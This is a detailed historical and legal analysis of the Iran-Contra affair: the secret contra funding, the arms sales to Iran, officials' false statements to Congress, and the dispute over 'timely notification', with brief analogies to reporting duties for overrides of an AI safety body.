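The administration first approached Israel, which declined. Then, in about May 1984, the Saudi ambassador offered $1 million a month. McFarlane told Reagan by putting a card in his morning briefing book, so that others at the briefing would be less likely to find out. Reagan returned the card with a note saying he was pleased. The Saudis agreed to give another $24 million in early 1985. In all, the president, McFarlane and the NSC staff raised $34 million from foreign countries, and private donors added $2.7 million.

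*Iran-Contra Affair* describes a meeting on June 25, 1984, at which Reagan's senior advisers discussed foreign funding. Casey favored it. Secretary of State George Shultz passed on a warning from the White House chief of staff, James Baker, that acting as a conduit for such money would be an "impeachable offense". McFarlane said nobody should do anything without an opinion from the Justice Department. He didn't mention that he already had the Saudi money, and that same day North arranged to transfer some of it to the contra leader Adolfo Calero. North's notes of his instructions include "No one in our govt. can be aware".

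The next day Attorney General William French Smith told Casey that he saw no legal problem, provided that the foreign governments used their own money and did not expect the United States to repay them. Casey said he would tell the intelligence committees if the option might be used. The committees first heard about the Saudi money in 1987. Casey may not have broken his promise at first, because McFarlane testified that he never told Casey about the contribution. But a promise of notice from the CIA gave the committees little assurance when the White House was keeping the money secret from the CIA as well.

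The October ban hurt the contras much less than its sponsors expected. *Iran-Contra Affair* notes that the ban caused no immediate crisis, because the contras were already receiving foreign money.

North recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and said Casey had suggested it. Secord and his business partner, Albert Hakim, bought weapons for the contras. At first the donors paid the contras directly. In July 1985 North took control of the money and steered later donations into Swiss accounts that Secord had set up, and Secord and Hakim's business, the Enterprise, began to run the supply operation itself. Raul, a White House lawyer, summarized the arrangement in *Declassification of Report* as giving Secord responsibilities that "the U. S. Government could not undertake" under the Boland amendment. By the fall of 1986 the Enterprise had six airplanes, boats, warehouses, a 6,250-foot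 runway and about $8 million in secret accounts, according to the abridged report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988).

This arrangement hid the supply operation from Congress. The 1974 law required a finding only for operations that were run by the CIA and paid for with appropriated money, and this one was outside both limits. Without a finding, there was no document to send to the committees. And because the Enterprise never needed money from Congress, the committees lost the chance to set conditions, as the senators had done in 1983.

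But the arrangement did not make North's operation lawful. The 1980 duty to report and Reagan's own directive still applied, yet no finding authorized the operation and Congress received no notice of it.

The evasion was more practical than legal. The committees usually relied on the CIA's director and the heads of other agencies for information, and most of them either didn't know about the operation or avoided finding out. Elliott Abrams, the State Department official responsible for the region, said he had been "careful not to ask North lots of questions". A duty to report overrides within a government AGI project could fail in the same way if the president had a different office or a private contractor do the work.

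### The false answers

While the operation ran, members of Congress asked about it directly, and officials misled them, some without knowing the truth themselves. Langhorne Motley, Abrams's predecessor, assured Congress that the administration was not asking other countries for money, but his colleagues had concealed the contributions from him. This was the old practice of plausible deniability, now used to protect the operation from Congress.

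Casey had less excuse. In April 1985 he told the Senate committee that the contras had been getting weapons "on their own" and that the CIA had honored the restrictions "in practice and in spirit". North testified that Casey had already recommended Secord to him for the supply work. Casey died in May 1987, before investigators could question him. Much of the evidence about what he knew therefore comes from North, who had an obvious reason to say that Casey had approved.

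In August 1985 major newspapers reported that North was giving the contras military advice. Representative Michael Barnes, who chaired a House subcommittee on the Western Hemisphere, asked McFarlane for all documents on North's contacts with contra leaders. Lee Hamilton, who now chaired the House intelligence committee, asked for a full account of what the NSC staff had done and for the legal justification.

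*Iran-Contra Affair* describes how the staff handled these requests. Poindexter, by then McFarlane's deputy, assigned North to draft the answer to Barnes. Poindexter later testified that his objective was "to withhold information". The officer in charge of the document search excluded North's office files, reasoning that they held mostly drafts and copies, and recommended that North sample his own appointment and telephone logs and describe their contents. There is no evidence that she knew what North was doing, but her search depended heavily on the man under investigation.

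Even this narrow search found about 50 relevant documents. McFarlane picked out six memos from North that he thought raised legitimate questions about compliance with the law. In one, North described trying to persuade a foreign official to permit a sale of antiaircraft missiles to the contras. In another, he looked for a way to "compensate" a Central American country for helping the contras, which is hard to reconcile with the attorney general's advice that donors must expect nothing in return. (McFarlane testified that he sought aid for that country on its merits.) In a third, North reported that the contras had spent most of their $24.5 million on arms and ammunition, and recommended asking the current donors for $15 to $20 million more.

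McFarlane replied to Hamilton on September 5 that neither he nor his staff had violated "the letter or spirit" of the restrictions. He also denied that the NSC staff had made, or would ever make, a parallel effort to support the fighting in Nicaragua. North drafted five more letters like it, which McFarlane signed in September and October. McFarlane later called the letters "too categorical", and North called them "erroneous, misleading, evasive, and wrong".

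Hamilton also questioned McFarlane in person that September, in the intelligence committee's secure room. He and his colleagues were skeptical and asked the same question in several ways. McFarlane kept denying it, and Hamilton told him, "I for one am willing to take you at your word." The committee dropped the inquiry. Hamilton later asked, "What can you do when they are so willing to lie?" He admitted that he had been wrong but thought he'd had little choice.

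He did have some choices, because the committee had a legal right to the documents it needed. It could have asked for the records behind McFarlane's account or questioned North directly. But either would have meant telling the national security adviser that the committee didn't trust his word, based on anonymous newspaper sources. The people who wrote the 1980 law expected courtesy between the branches to settle such questions, but here it helped the officials who were lying.

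Barnes, one of the members who had asked about the secret operation, was harder to satisfy. Carl Channell, a fundraiser who worked with North, ran television advertisements attacking Barnes and later boasted to North of having helped to "ensure Congressman Barnes's defeat".

In the summer of 1986 Poindexter, who had replaced McFarlane, repeated the assurances to congressional committees. This time the House intelligence committee heard from North. With Poindexter's approval, North told its members that he was not raising money for the contras or giving them military advice. Questioning the right witness did not get them the truth, because he was willing to mislead them and they had no documents to contradict him.

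On October 5, 1986, the Sandinistas shot down one of Secord's supply planes over Nicaragua. Three of the crew died. The fourth, an American named Eugene Hasenfus, was captured and said he had been delivering military supplies for the CIA. The Enterprise was actually running the flights, but his account was closer to the truth than the official response. Reagan and several spokesmen told the public that the government had no connection with the plane, and Abrams and other senior officials gave Congress similar assurances.

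Officials kept concealing the money even after the operation was exposed. Abrams testified to several committees without revealing that he had successfully solicited $10 million from Brunei. Two months after the crash, McFarlane told congressional committees that he knew of no contributions from Saudi Arabia. In fact he and the president had discussed and welcomed $32 million from the Saudis. (Several of these statements later led to criminal charges.)

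All this was partly meant to buy time. Poindexter testified that the staff was willing to take risks to keep the contras alive "until we could eventually win the legislative battle". They won it in October 1986, when Congress authorized the $100 million, the same month that the Sandinistas captured Hasenfus. The members who debated that aid had been told that the NSC staff was obeying the earlier ban.

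### The diversion of the Iran money

The Enterprise also handled the secret arms sales to Iran, which gave North another source of money. In November 1985 Israel advanced the Enterprise $1 million, which North and Secord described as transport costs for a shipment of 120 antiaircraft missiles. Only 18 were shipped, which left more than $800,000 unspent. North told the Enterprise to keep the money and spend it on the contras.

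After that, North planned for a surplus. The Enterprise bought missiles from the US government and charged the Iranians much more for them. A sale of 1,000 antitank missiles in February 1986 made a profit of over $6 million, and a sale of missile parts that May made over $8 million. He used part of the money for the contras and part for other covert work, including a ship for a secret mission. But most of the profits stayed with the Enterprise instead of going to the contras. North and Poindexter claimed they had not known this.

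The diversion made the Enterprise partly independent of donors as well as of Congress. North testified that Casey wanted a permanent covert capability that he could "pull off the shelf and use at a moment's notice". The investigators concluded that this capability existed by mid-1986. Profits from one such operation could pay for the next, and neither would appear in a budget.

Poindexter said he approved the diversion himself and saw it as carrying out the president's policy of finding money outside the budget. According to extracts from the congressional report printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), he believed Reagan would have approved it if asked, but Reagan said he would not have. North testified that he sent Poindexter five or six memos seeking the president's approval. Poindexter remembered none of them, and investigators found only one.

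The Independent Counsel, the prosecutor who later investigated the affair, decided that he could not prove Reagan knew of the criminal conduct. But he concluded that Reagan had created the conditions for other people's crimes, in part by being openly determined to sustain the contras despite the ban.

### Did the ban cover the NSC staff?

Poindexter and North argued that the Boland amendment's ban on aid never applied to them. The amendment named the CIA, the Defense Department and agencies or entities "involved in intelligence activities", and they considered the NSC staff a group of presidential advisers, not an intelligence agency. The President's Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House advisory body, agreed that the amendment did not limit the staff. A separate argument about the money relied on the attorney general's advice that foreign governments could spend their own funds on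 the contras.

The argument has some basis, since Congress could have named the NSC in the amendment and didn't. But the amendment covered any entity *involved* in intelligence activities, whether or not it was called an intelligence agency, and by 1985 North was running a covert paramilitary operation and passing intelligence to the contras. Even if the ban didn't cover the NSC staff when Congress passed it, it did once they began doing this work. Pointing to the foreign donations doesn't fully answer this objection, because North was doing the work on a government salary.

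Boland told the House that the measure "clearly ends U.S. support for the war in Nicaragua". The administration read it as allowing the National Security Council staff to run the war in place of the CIA, which few of those who voted for it can have intended. The Tower Commission, which Reagan appointed to review the affair, listed the amendment among the laws his administration may have violated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aftermath of the Tower Report*.

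McFarlane, who ran the NSC staff when the ban passed, also thought it "governed our actions". Poindexter disagreed, and neither man sought a legal opinion on the question.

The officials' letters to Congress are the hardest evidence to reconcile with their defense. When Hamilton asked for the legal justification in August 1985, McFarlane assured him that the staff was complying with the ban. If the staff believed that the ban didn't apply to it, McFarlane could have said so. Hamilton would probably have disagreed, and Congress could have amended the law to name the NSC.

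## The arms sales to Iran, 1985 to 1986, and the order not to tell Congress

In December 1985 and January 1986, President Reagan signed three findings for the arms sales to Iran, and he ordered his officials not to report the sales to Congress. He never signed a finding for the contra supply operation.

The administration wanted to free the seven American hostages in Lebanon and to counter Soviet influence in Iran, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, part of the final report by the prosecutor Lawrence Walsh. In May 1985 an intelligence estimate requested by CIA director William Casey warned that Soviet influence in Iran was growing and suggested that the West might lift its restrictions on selling arms there. In June the NSC staff proposed encouraging allies to sell Iran selected military equipment. Casey endorsed the proposal, but Secretary of State George Shultz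 and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger opposed it in writing. The day after the proposal went out, Reagan told a press conference that "America will never make concessions to terrorists".

### The first missiles, August and September 1985

In July 1985 an Israeli official, David Kimche, told national security adviser Robert McFarlane that Iranians in contact with Israel could get the hostages released but would expect something in return, probably weapons. Their go-between was Manucher Ghorbanifar, a businessman. The CIA distrusted him and had advised other agencies in 1984 to avoid him. He asked for 100 American TOW antitank missiles.

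In early August, McFarlane briefed Reagan, Vice President Bush and the senior cabinet members at the White House residence, according to testimony reported by the Los Angeles Times (1987). Shultz and Weinberger objected again. Reagan still let Israel sell the missiles from its own stocks and promised to replace them.

Israel delivered 96 TOWs on August 20, and the kidnappers released nobody. Ghorbanifar claimed that the missiles had reached the wrong people, and then asked for 400 more in exchange for a single hostage. Israel delivered 408 on September 14, and the kidnappers freed the Reverend Benjamin Weir the next day. McFarlane had asked for William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut, but Buckley had been dead for at least two months. (The Tower Commission counted 508 missiles in the two deliveries, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), but later investigators settled on 504.)

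Reagan signed no finding for these deliveries, although his own directive of January 1985 required a written one for every covert action. As a result, nobody can say exactly when he approved them. The Office of Independent Counsel could establish only that he had decided by August 23, when he wrote in his diary that some decisions had been "easy to make". By then the first missiles had been in Iran for three days. According to the Los Angeles Times, Reagan told the Tower Commission first that he had approved the first shipments, then that he hadn't, and finally that he didn't know. The congressional committees and Walsh both concluded that he had approved them, but without a signed and dated finding they had to rely on other people's testimony and a few lines in his diary.

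### The HAWK flight and the finding that followed it

In November Israel planned a larger deal, in which it would send Iran 80 HAWK antiaircraft missiles and the kidnappers would release all the hostages. McFarlane told Reagan and Bush about the shipment in advance. He also told Oliver North, who was arranging the American replacements, to keep each order below $14 million because he believed officials would have to report anything larger to Congress.

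When Weinberger asked his department about supplying HAWKs, his military assistant, Colin Powell, had Pentagon officials prepare a negative answer. Their memo questioned whether the sale was legal and whether it was wise.

The Israelis then had trouble getting the missiles to Iran. CIA officers tried to help through their contacts abroad, then provided a plane from an airline the agency secretly owned. The plane delivered 18 HAWKs, but the kidnappers again released nobody.

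The CIA's part in the flight created a new legal problem, because Hughes-Ryan required a finding for the agency's covert operations. Bruemmer and Silverberg explain that the CIA did not think all support to another agency required one. Attorney General Edwin Meese also told the Tower Commission that "peripheral or indirect" help did not require a finding. But flying missiles to Iran was a direct part of the plan to arm it. Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, concluded that the president could sign a finding retroactively.

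Reagan signed the finding on December 5, 1985, ten days after the flight. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair described it as "a straight arms-for-hostages finding" with no mention of improving relations with Iran. John Poindexter, who had just succeeded McFarlane, testified that the CIA's deputy director had been very anxious to get it signed, but Poindexter was never happy with it.

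By December 5 the president could only approve what the CIA had done or leave its officers without legal protection. The Office of Independent Counsel's *President Reagan*, another chapter of the final report, found no evidence that Reagan knew beforehand that the CIA would help with the flight. The presidential finding therefore made him formally responsible for a decision that, as far as anyone can show, he had not made.

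Two days later Reagan met his advisers again, and Weinberger told him the sales were illegal. Poindexter had apparently passed on North's prediction that the kidnappers would probably kill the hostages if the shipments stopped. Reagan said he could explain to the American people that he had broken a statute, but not that he had let the hostages die to obey one. When Walsh's office interviewed Reagan in 1992, he no longer remembered the conversation but said he still held that view.

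McFarlane, who by then had left his post, met Ghorbanifar and the Israelis in London and recommended ending the sales. Casey and Poindexter wanted to continue them.

### Who wrote the order not to tell Congress

On January 2, 1986, Amiram Nir, an adviser to Israel's prime minister, proposed a new plan to the White House. Israel would sell Iran 4,000 TOW missiles, and the kidnappers would release the remaining hostages after the first 500 arrived. If they did, the United States would replace the missiles. Poindexter immediately recognized that the plan needed a finding, and noted that they were "already pregnant for 500", referring to the TOWs that Israel had sent in 1985 without a finding.

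According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, a CIA staff lawyer who did not know about the December document wrote the first draft of the new finding. It included the usual sentence telling the Director of Central Intelligence to report the operation to the intelligence committees. On January 3 Sporkin put that sentence in brackets and wrote an alternative above it, under which the director would "refrain from reporting" until the president directed otherwise. Sporkin meant to give the president a clear choice between the two.

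That night North showed Sporkin a version containing only the second alternative. Poindexter had approved the change, and North assumed that Reagan had too. North's covering memo recommended that Reagan use his constitutional authority to withhold notice until he considered it appropriate. North had acknowledged in an earlier draft that the Israeli sales were "technically a violation" of the arms export embargo on Iran, but he removed that acknowledgment.

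Reagan signed the finding by mistake on January 6, when Poindexter brought it to the morning briefing as a draft for discussion. Reagan read it, agreed with it and signed it, a day before the full group of advisers discussed the plan. After they changed the arrangements for supplying the missiles, Reagan signed a nearly identical finding on January 17. This time he didn't read the covering memo. Poindexter summarized it aloud and recorded the president's approval on it.

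So Reagan probably never saw the two alternatives side by side, as Sporkin had intended him to. But he read the January 6 finding and later testified that he had directed his officials not to notify Congress, so it would be too generous to conclude that his staff tricked him into silence.

The order gave no date or event after which Congress would be told. The 1980 law placed the duty to keep the committees informed directly on the Director of Central Intelligence, and the president was now telling him not to perform it.

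### Choosing the law with the looser duty to report

Nir's plan fell under the Arms Export Control Act, which barred allies such as Israel from passing American weapons to another country unless the United States could lawfully sell them there itself. The United States could not lawfully sell them to Iran, which Shultz had officially declared a supporter of terrorism in 1984.

According to extracts in the Los Angeles Times, the act also required the president to report to the Speaker of the House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at least 30 days before agreeing to transfer major equipment worth $14 million or more. On January 7 North discussed with Nir how to avoid this requirement. North's notes show that he wanted Israel to buy the replacements over several months, in lots below the reporting limit, to avoid "raising eyebrows".

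Noel Koch, the Pentagon official negotiating the price with Israel, was also worried about the $14 million limit. A colleague advised him to "go black", meaning that the Defense Department would sell the missiles to the CIA under the Economy Act, which allows one agency to supply another, and the CIA would send them to Iran under a finding. The CIA's lawyers reached a similar conclusion. According to *Iran-Contra Affair*, they ruled out the Israeli route because Iran was ineligible and the export laws required notice to Congress, which the planners had already decided not to give.

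The decision to keep Congress uninformed therefore came before the choice of law and helped determine it. Attorney General Meese's advice changed along with the plan. On January 7 he told the president's advisers that it would be lawful for Israel to sell the missiles and for the United States to replace them. On January 16 he said that Israel should not use its own stocks and that the United States should sell directly to the Iranians. He said one advantage of direct sales was that they would avoid the export law's reporting requirements.

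Meese based his advice on a 1981 opinion by his predecessor, William French Smith, who had allowed arms transfers outside the export laws for "a significant intelligence objective". But the Office of Independent Counsel points out that Smith had also said the intelligence committees must be told. Meese and Sporkin instead advised Reagan that he could withhold notice from every member of Congress, including the Gang of Eight.

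The intelligence law's duty to report was in one respect stricter than the export law's. Congress had recently specified that an intelligence agency's transfer of arms worth more than $1 million to an outside recipient counted as a "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The CIA expected to pay $21 million for 4,000 TOWs, so the first 1,000 would cost more than $5 million. But the intelligence law gave the administration room to argue about when the report was due. It contained a reservation for the president's constitutional authority and the phrase "in a timely fashion", while the export law had a deadline of 30 days. If more than one statute could cover an override of an AI safety body, a president who wanted to keep the override secret would have the same reason to prefer the vaguer one.

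### Two objectors and a small circle

Shultz and Weinberger argued against the plan at the January 7 meeting. Shultz said later that the lack of opposition from the others "almost seemed unreal". Nobody told him Reagan had signed a finding the day before. Weinberger again said the sale would violate the export law. When Koch asked him a few days later whether somebody might go to jail, Weinberger said yes, though Koch didn't take the answer seriously.

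According to Sporkin, Weinberger asked at the January 16 meeting for time to have his lawyers examine the new arrangement. Casey soon reported that Weinberger had called to say the lawyers agreed with it. Weinberger later could not remember such a review or find anyone at the Pentagon who had done one.

North also kept intelligence reports from Secretaries Shultz and Weinberger. In September 1985 he arranged for reports on Ghorbanifar to go only to McFarlane, Casey, himself and one officer on the staff of the Joint Chiefs. Weinberger later found out and had himself added to the list.

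But both men knew more than this treatment suggests. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* describes notes by Shultz's executive assistant, which investigators did not receive until 1990 and 1991. The notes showed that, contrary to his early testimony, Shultz had known of the plans for the 1985 shipments and of the deliveries. They showed that he also knew about the 1986 shipments. Weinberger eventually ordered his department to supply the weapons. *Report to the Chairman, Senate and House Select Committees* (1987) states that the department transferred a total of 2,008 TOWs and 3,976 HAWK spare parts to the CIA.

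Neither man told Congress. Weinberger arguably had a legal duty to, since the 1980 law covered the head of every department involved in intelligence activities, and his department was supplying the missiles. His silence is understandable, because the president had heard his objections and overruled them, the attorney general had declared the plan legal, and going to the committees would have meant defying a direct order. But although two of the most senior members of the cabinet thought the policy was a serious mistake, their objections had no effect outside the meeting, because the members of Congress who might have agreed with them didn't know the policy existed.

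### The chances to tell Congress

Reagan could have told the committees at any time, and each delivery gave him a natural occasion to reconsider.

| Delivery to Iran | Weapons | What happened to the hostages |
|---|---|---|
| August 20, 1985 | 96 TOWs | The kidnappers released nobody. |
| September 14, 1985 | 408 TOWs | They released Weir the next day. |
| November 1985 | 18 HAWKs | They released nobody. |
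| February 1986 | 1,000 TOWs | They released nobody. |
| May 1986 | First installment of HAWK parts | They released nobody. |
| August 1986 | Remaining HAWK parts | They had released Father Lawrence Jenco on July 26. |
| October 1986 | 500 TOWs | They released David Jacobsen on November 2. |

The February delivery was probably the best opportunity for Congress to question the sales. The memo that Poindexter summarized for Reagan on January 17 proposed stopping the sales if the kidnappers did not release all the hostages after the first 1,000 missiles. None were released, but the sales continued. In May McFarlane led a secret mission to Tehran, where the Iranians claimed they had promised only to try to get the hostages released. A committee that had read the January memo could have asked after the February delivery or the May mission why the president was still selling arms.

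In August 1986 Congress amended the arms export law to prohibit shipments to countries that supported terrorism, unless the president determined that the shipment was important to the national interest and sent Congress a report justifying it. The State Department's lawyer, Abraham Sofaer, later noticed that the administration had made a delivery after the amendment without sending a report. The Justice Department decided that the amendment did not apply because, in its view, the president was acting outside the export law.

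The administration's main stated reason for not telling Congress was the hostages' safety. According to the Office of Independent Counsel, officials held that notice was not yet "timely" while the hostages' lives were at risk. The Justice Department issued its formal defense of the delay, *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement* (1986), six weeks after the sales became public.

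Walsh rightly thought that the concern for the hostages was not frivolous. A leak could have ended the talks and might have led the kidnappers to kill someone. But by this reasoning the time for notice might never have come, because the kidnappers could always take more people, and terrorists in Lebanon did seize two more Americans in September 1986. Sporkin had suggested a more definite arrangement in January. The president would wait until the operation had succeeded and then brief only the chairman and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee, though this would still have allowed indefinite silence if the operation kept failing.

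The fear of leaks is also hard to reconcile with how many outsiders knew about the sales. Ghorbanifar took a CIA lie detector test on January 11, and the examiner concluded that he had lied on 13 of 15 questions. Casey found a way to keep dealing with him anyway. Israeli arms dealers also knew, as did Secord and Hakim of the Enterprise, and the Iranians could expose the deal at any time. Telling eight congressional leaders would have added some risk, but they were surely more reliable than Ghorbanifar.

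Reagan's remarks on December 7 suggest another reason. He believed the hostages might die if he obeyed the export law, and congressional leaders might have insisted that he obey it. If so, he had reason not to tell them even if he trusted them to keep the secret.

In a speech after the Tower Commission reported, transcribed by American Rhetoric, Reagan admitted that he had asked so many questions about the hostages' welfare that he "didn't ask enough" about the rest of the plan. Members of Congress would also have worried about the hostages, but they would have been less committed to the plan and more likely to ask about it.

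### Exposure and the false accounts of November 1986

On November 3, 1986, the Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* revealed that the United States had been secretly selling arms to Iran. Three days later Reagan told reporters that the story had "no foundation".

On November 10 he met his senior advisers to discuss a public statement. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Edwin Meese III* reconstructs the meeting from the participants' notes. Poindexter began his account of American involvement with the finding of January 17 and left out the approval of the 1985 shipments. He claimed that officials had learned of Israel's sales only in 1986, after discovering a warehouse of American weapons in Portugal. Nobody corrected him, although almost everyone in the room knew this was false.

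Two days later the administration finally briefed members of Congress. It invited Senator Robert Dole, Senate Minority Leader Robert Byrd, and Representatives Jim Wright and Dick Cheney. Only Dole and Byrd belonged to the Gang of Eight. Byrd asked when the contacts with Iran had begun. Poindexter said 1985, but claimed that there had been "no transfer of material" before the January finding. The following day he gave reporters a slightly more accurate account, telling them, on condition that they not name him, that another country had made one earlier shipment "in our interests".

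Reagan addressed the nation that evening. He admitted sending Iran small amounts of defensive weapons, and said that the relevant committees were being "fully informed" and that his administration had broken no laws. White House counsel Peter Wallison had tried to keep the last claim out of the speech because Poindexter wouldn't give him the facts he needed to check it. Charles Cooper, the Justice Department lawyer assigned to the question, told Wallison that same evening that he had been working on it for "about a day".

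The shipment of HAWKs was the most dangerous part of the story, since the CIA had taken part without a finding. The CIA's chronology of the arms sales was fairly accurate but omitted the diversion of money to the contras. According to the Office of Independent Counsel, McFarlane, Poindexter, North and others tried to falsify the chronology to distance the administration from the 1985 shipments. The Office also says that Clair George, who ran the CIA's covert operations, misled Congress by saying that the agency had given no support before 1986. When asked about press reports of earlier shipments, he replied that they "could be true, but it wasn't us."

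Around November 21, Poindexter tore up the December finding. According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair, he said it would have embarrassed the president politically. It was also the best evidence that Reagan had approved the CIA's part in the HAWK flight, even if only afterwards. Meese began an inquiry into the arms sales the same day. The Levin Center reports that Poindexter warned North that investigators would search his office, and that North and his secretary altered thousands of documents and shredded many others. The investigators still found a memo about the diversion.

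Shultz told Meese on November 22 that Reagan had known of the HAWK shipment in advance. Two days later Meese told Reagan and his senior advisers that the shipment might have been illegal but that the president "did not know". Again nobody, including Reagan and Shultz, objected. After the meeting Shultz told his assistant that the others were "rearranging the record".

The three main investigations differed over how many people had taken part in the deception. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Tower Commission blamed North and Poindexter for directing it and found no cause to blame Bush. The congressional committees criticized Meese for telling the press on November 25 that Reagan had not learned of the HAWK shipment until February 1986, but treated this as an isolated error. The Office of Independent Counsel concluded that Meese's statement was part of an attempt to protect the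 president by denying that he had known. Walsh had better evidence, including notes of the November 24 meeting taken by Weinberger and by Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff. But he got the notes so late that the participants could plausibly say they had forgotten what happened.

### How long Congress waited

The January 17 finding remained secret for 290 days, until the magazine report of November 3, 1986. That report came 333 days after the retroactive finding of December 5, 1985, and 440 days after the first missile delivery on August 20, 1985.

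These figures measure the time until the press exposed the sales, not the time until Congress received notice. Officials first briefed congressional leaders nine days after the exposure, but they concealed the 1985 shipments and so did not give the full account the 1980 law required. The false account Meese gave at a meeting on November 24 stayed hidden much longer. Walsh did not obtain the notes of that meeting until late 1991 and 1992, more than five years after the first missiles reached Iran.

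## The dispute over whether withholding notice was lawful, 1986 to 1987

The Reagan administration's main legal defense for keeping the Iran arms sales from Congress dates from December 17, 1986, six weeks after the press exposed them. Charles Cooper wrote it as head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions guide the whole executive branch. *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) concluded that Reagan could lawfully wait to tell Congress until he believed that disclosure would no longer interfere with the operation's success.

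Cooper was not neutral. Attorney General Edwin Meese, who had advised Reagan in January that he could withhold notice, had asked for the opinion. Cooper admitted in a footnote that he had written under "urgent time pressures" and was setting out the support for the president's position without trying to weigh both sides. He also conceded that the law's vague wording left room to dispute how strong that position was.

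His account of the facts also favored the president. He described a diplomatic effort of "the past several months" to improve relations with Iran, in which small shipments of defensive arms would show good faith and might also help the hostages. He left out the 1985 deliveries and the December 1985 finding, which had described a plain trade of arms for hostages. So even if his reasoning was right, he applied it to an operation that was easier to defend than the one Reagan had approved.

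### The OLC argument, premise by premise

Cooper began with the Constitution, which gives the president "the executive Power" without defining it. He took this power to include all of a sovereign's traditional discretion in dealing with other countries, except what the Constitution gives to another branch. George Washington had declared the country neutral in the war between France and Britain without consulting Congress. And in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

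*Curtiss-Wright* is weaker support than that phrase suggests. Congress had passed a law letting the president embargo arms sales to a war zone in South America, so the Court did not need to decide what he could have done without Congress's permission, let alone against its instructions. Critics had therefore dismissed the Court's broad language as an aside. Cooper acknowledged the criticism in a footnote but thought the language was essential to the Court's reasoning.

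Cooper next argued that secret negotiations and intelligence operations lie "at the very heart" of the president's power. John Jay had written in *The Federalist* that people with useful intelligence would trust the president, but not the Senate, to keep their secrets. Washington had refused to give treaty papers to the House even after negotiations had ended, so Cooper reasoned that a president could certainly refuse while they were still going on.

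Cooper also argued that the president may protect Americans abroad on his own authority. He cited an 1860 ruling in favor of a naval commander who, on the president's orders, had bombarded a Nicaraguan town after violence against Americans there. Cooper wrote that if a president may use military force to protect Americans, he may surely use the milder means Reagan chose.

That may well be true, but a power to act does not automatically include a power to conceal the action from Congress. Although the 1980 law did not forbid Reagan to sell arms for hostages, it required his administration to tell a few members of Congress. In a footnote, Cooper also mentioned an 1868 statute that authorizes presidents to use means short of war to free Americans unjustly held by foreign governments. He left out the statute's requirement that the president report the facts to Congress "as soon as practicable".

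Cooper argued that the president's power over foreign policy is so broad that almost any limit on it raises a constitutional question, and that lawyers must therefore resolve every ambiguity in a statute in the president's favor. He applied this rule to the 1980 law, which opens by reserving each branch's constitutional authority and lets the president report "in a timely fashion" when he has given no prior notice.

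During the 1980 debate, Senator Jacob Javits asked what could justify keeping information from both the committees and the eight leaders. Walter Huddleston, the bill's sponsor, replied that only a claim of constitutional authority could. Cooper used this answer as evidence that Congress had recognized an independent presidential power, and argued that any further limit on that power, including the duty of timely notice, should be read narrowly. But Huddleston had added in the same reply that the president "would not be able to claim the identical authority to withhold timely notice".

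Cooper turned last to the word "timely". The Senate committee had explained in 1980 that keeping Congress "fully and currently informed", the duty in ordinary cases, meant arranging notice without delay, but it had not explained "timely" in the same way. Cooper concluded that the word left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to report, and that his choice should stand unless it was "manifestly and indisputably unreasonable". Several linked operations might count as one, in which case the report would not be due until the last had ended.

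He supported this by arguing that permission to withhold prior notice would be meaningless if the president could not also stay silent until the operation was over. That argument is plainly wrong, because in William Colby's example of the midnight cable, a president would gain a great deal from being able to act at once and report the next morning.

Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, had taken a different view of long operations, telling the Senate in 1980 that activities lasting an extended period "should generally be shared with the Congress at their inception". Cooper replied that Turner had said "generally", and had not considered long operations that also put lives at risk. That is a fair reading of Turner's words. But even though Turner was arguing against a strict duty of prior notice, he treated an operation's length as a reason to tell Congress, while Cooper treated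 it as a reason to keep waiting.

Section 502, a separate provision on intelligence spending, generally limited funds to activities about which Congress had received prior notice. Cooper conceded that, read literally, it might require advance notice whenever agencies spent these funds on covert operations. But he called it "clumsily drafted" and read into it the same permission to wait.

### The majority's reply

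In *Iran-Contra Affair*, published in November 1987, the majority of the congressional investigators found that the failure to report the NSC staff's support for the contras violated section 501, whereas the delay in reporting the Iran sales "abused whatever flexibility Congress built into the statute".

Under section 501, only the president could delay notice. Reagan had made no such decision about the contra operation, and he publicly denied knowing about it. The investigators found the same violation in a smaller operation, in which the NSC staff used Drug Enforcement Administration agents to try to free the hostages. Again, nobody told Congress, and the president had not decided to withhold notice. But Reagan had deliberately chosen not to report the Iran sales, so for those the majority had to show that he had misused discretion the law gave him.

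They based this on what senators had said in 1980. Huddleston had believed that a president could withhold prior notice only when there was no time to give it, and that the committees should then hear "as soon as possible". Daniel Inouye had said he could imagine withholding prior notice only if the nation was under attack and the president had no time to consult.

These statements are good evidence of what the bill's supporters wanted, but they don't prove that Congress enacted it. Both men described their own beliefs about the Constitution. Huddleston acknowledged that the executive branch disagreed, and expected the two sides to work matters out "in a practical way". The majority itself described the 1980 wording as a compromise that let the branches continue to disagree. Inouye later chaired the Senate's Iran-Contra committee, so its members were partly quoting their own chairman.

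The majority had a better argument about the reason for the delay. The administration had plenty of time to tell Congress, and its only stated reason for waiting was that a leak might endanger the hostages. The investigators found no evidence for this, and the hostages were valuable to their captors only while alive. The intelligence committees often received secrets that could cost American lives if exposed. If Reagan feared leaks, he could have told only the Gang of Eight.

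The investigators concluded that the administration had not told Congress because it expected Congress to object and knew that the secretaries of state and defense would not defend the plan. They thought the administration might have dropped the sales rather than disclose them. If so, having to give notice would have stopped the sales before any member of Congress objected.

Their most important objection was that an administration can find strong arguments for keeping any covert action secret. If it can use those arguments to withhold notice "where its plans are most suspect", they wrote, section 501 is "all but nullified". Cooper would have answered that a president still could not delay in a manifestly unreasonable way. But while the operation stays secret, only the president and his subordinates know about the delay, so no one else can challenge it as unreasonable. A duty to report overrides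 of an AI safety body "promptly", with no fixed deadline, would have the same weakness.

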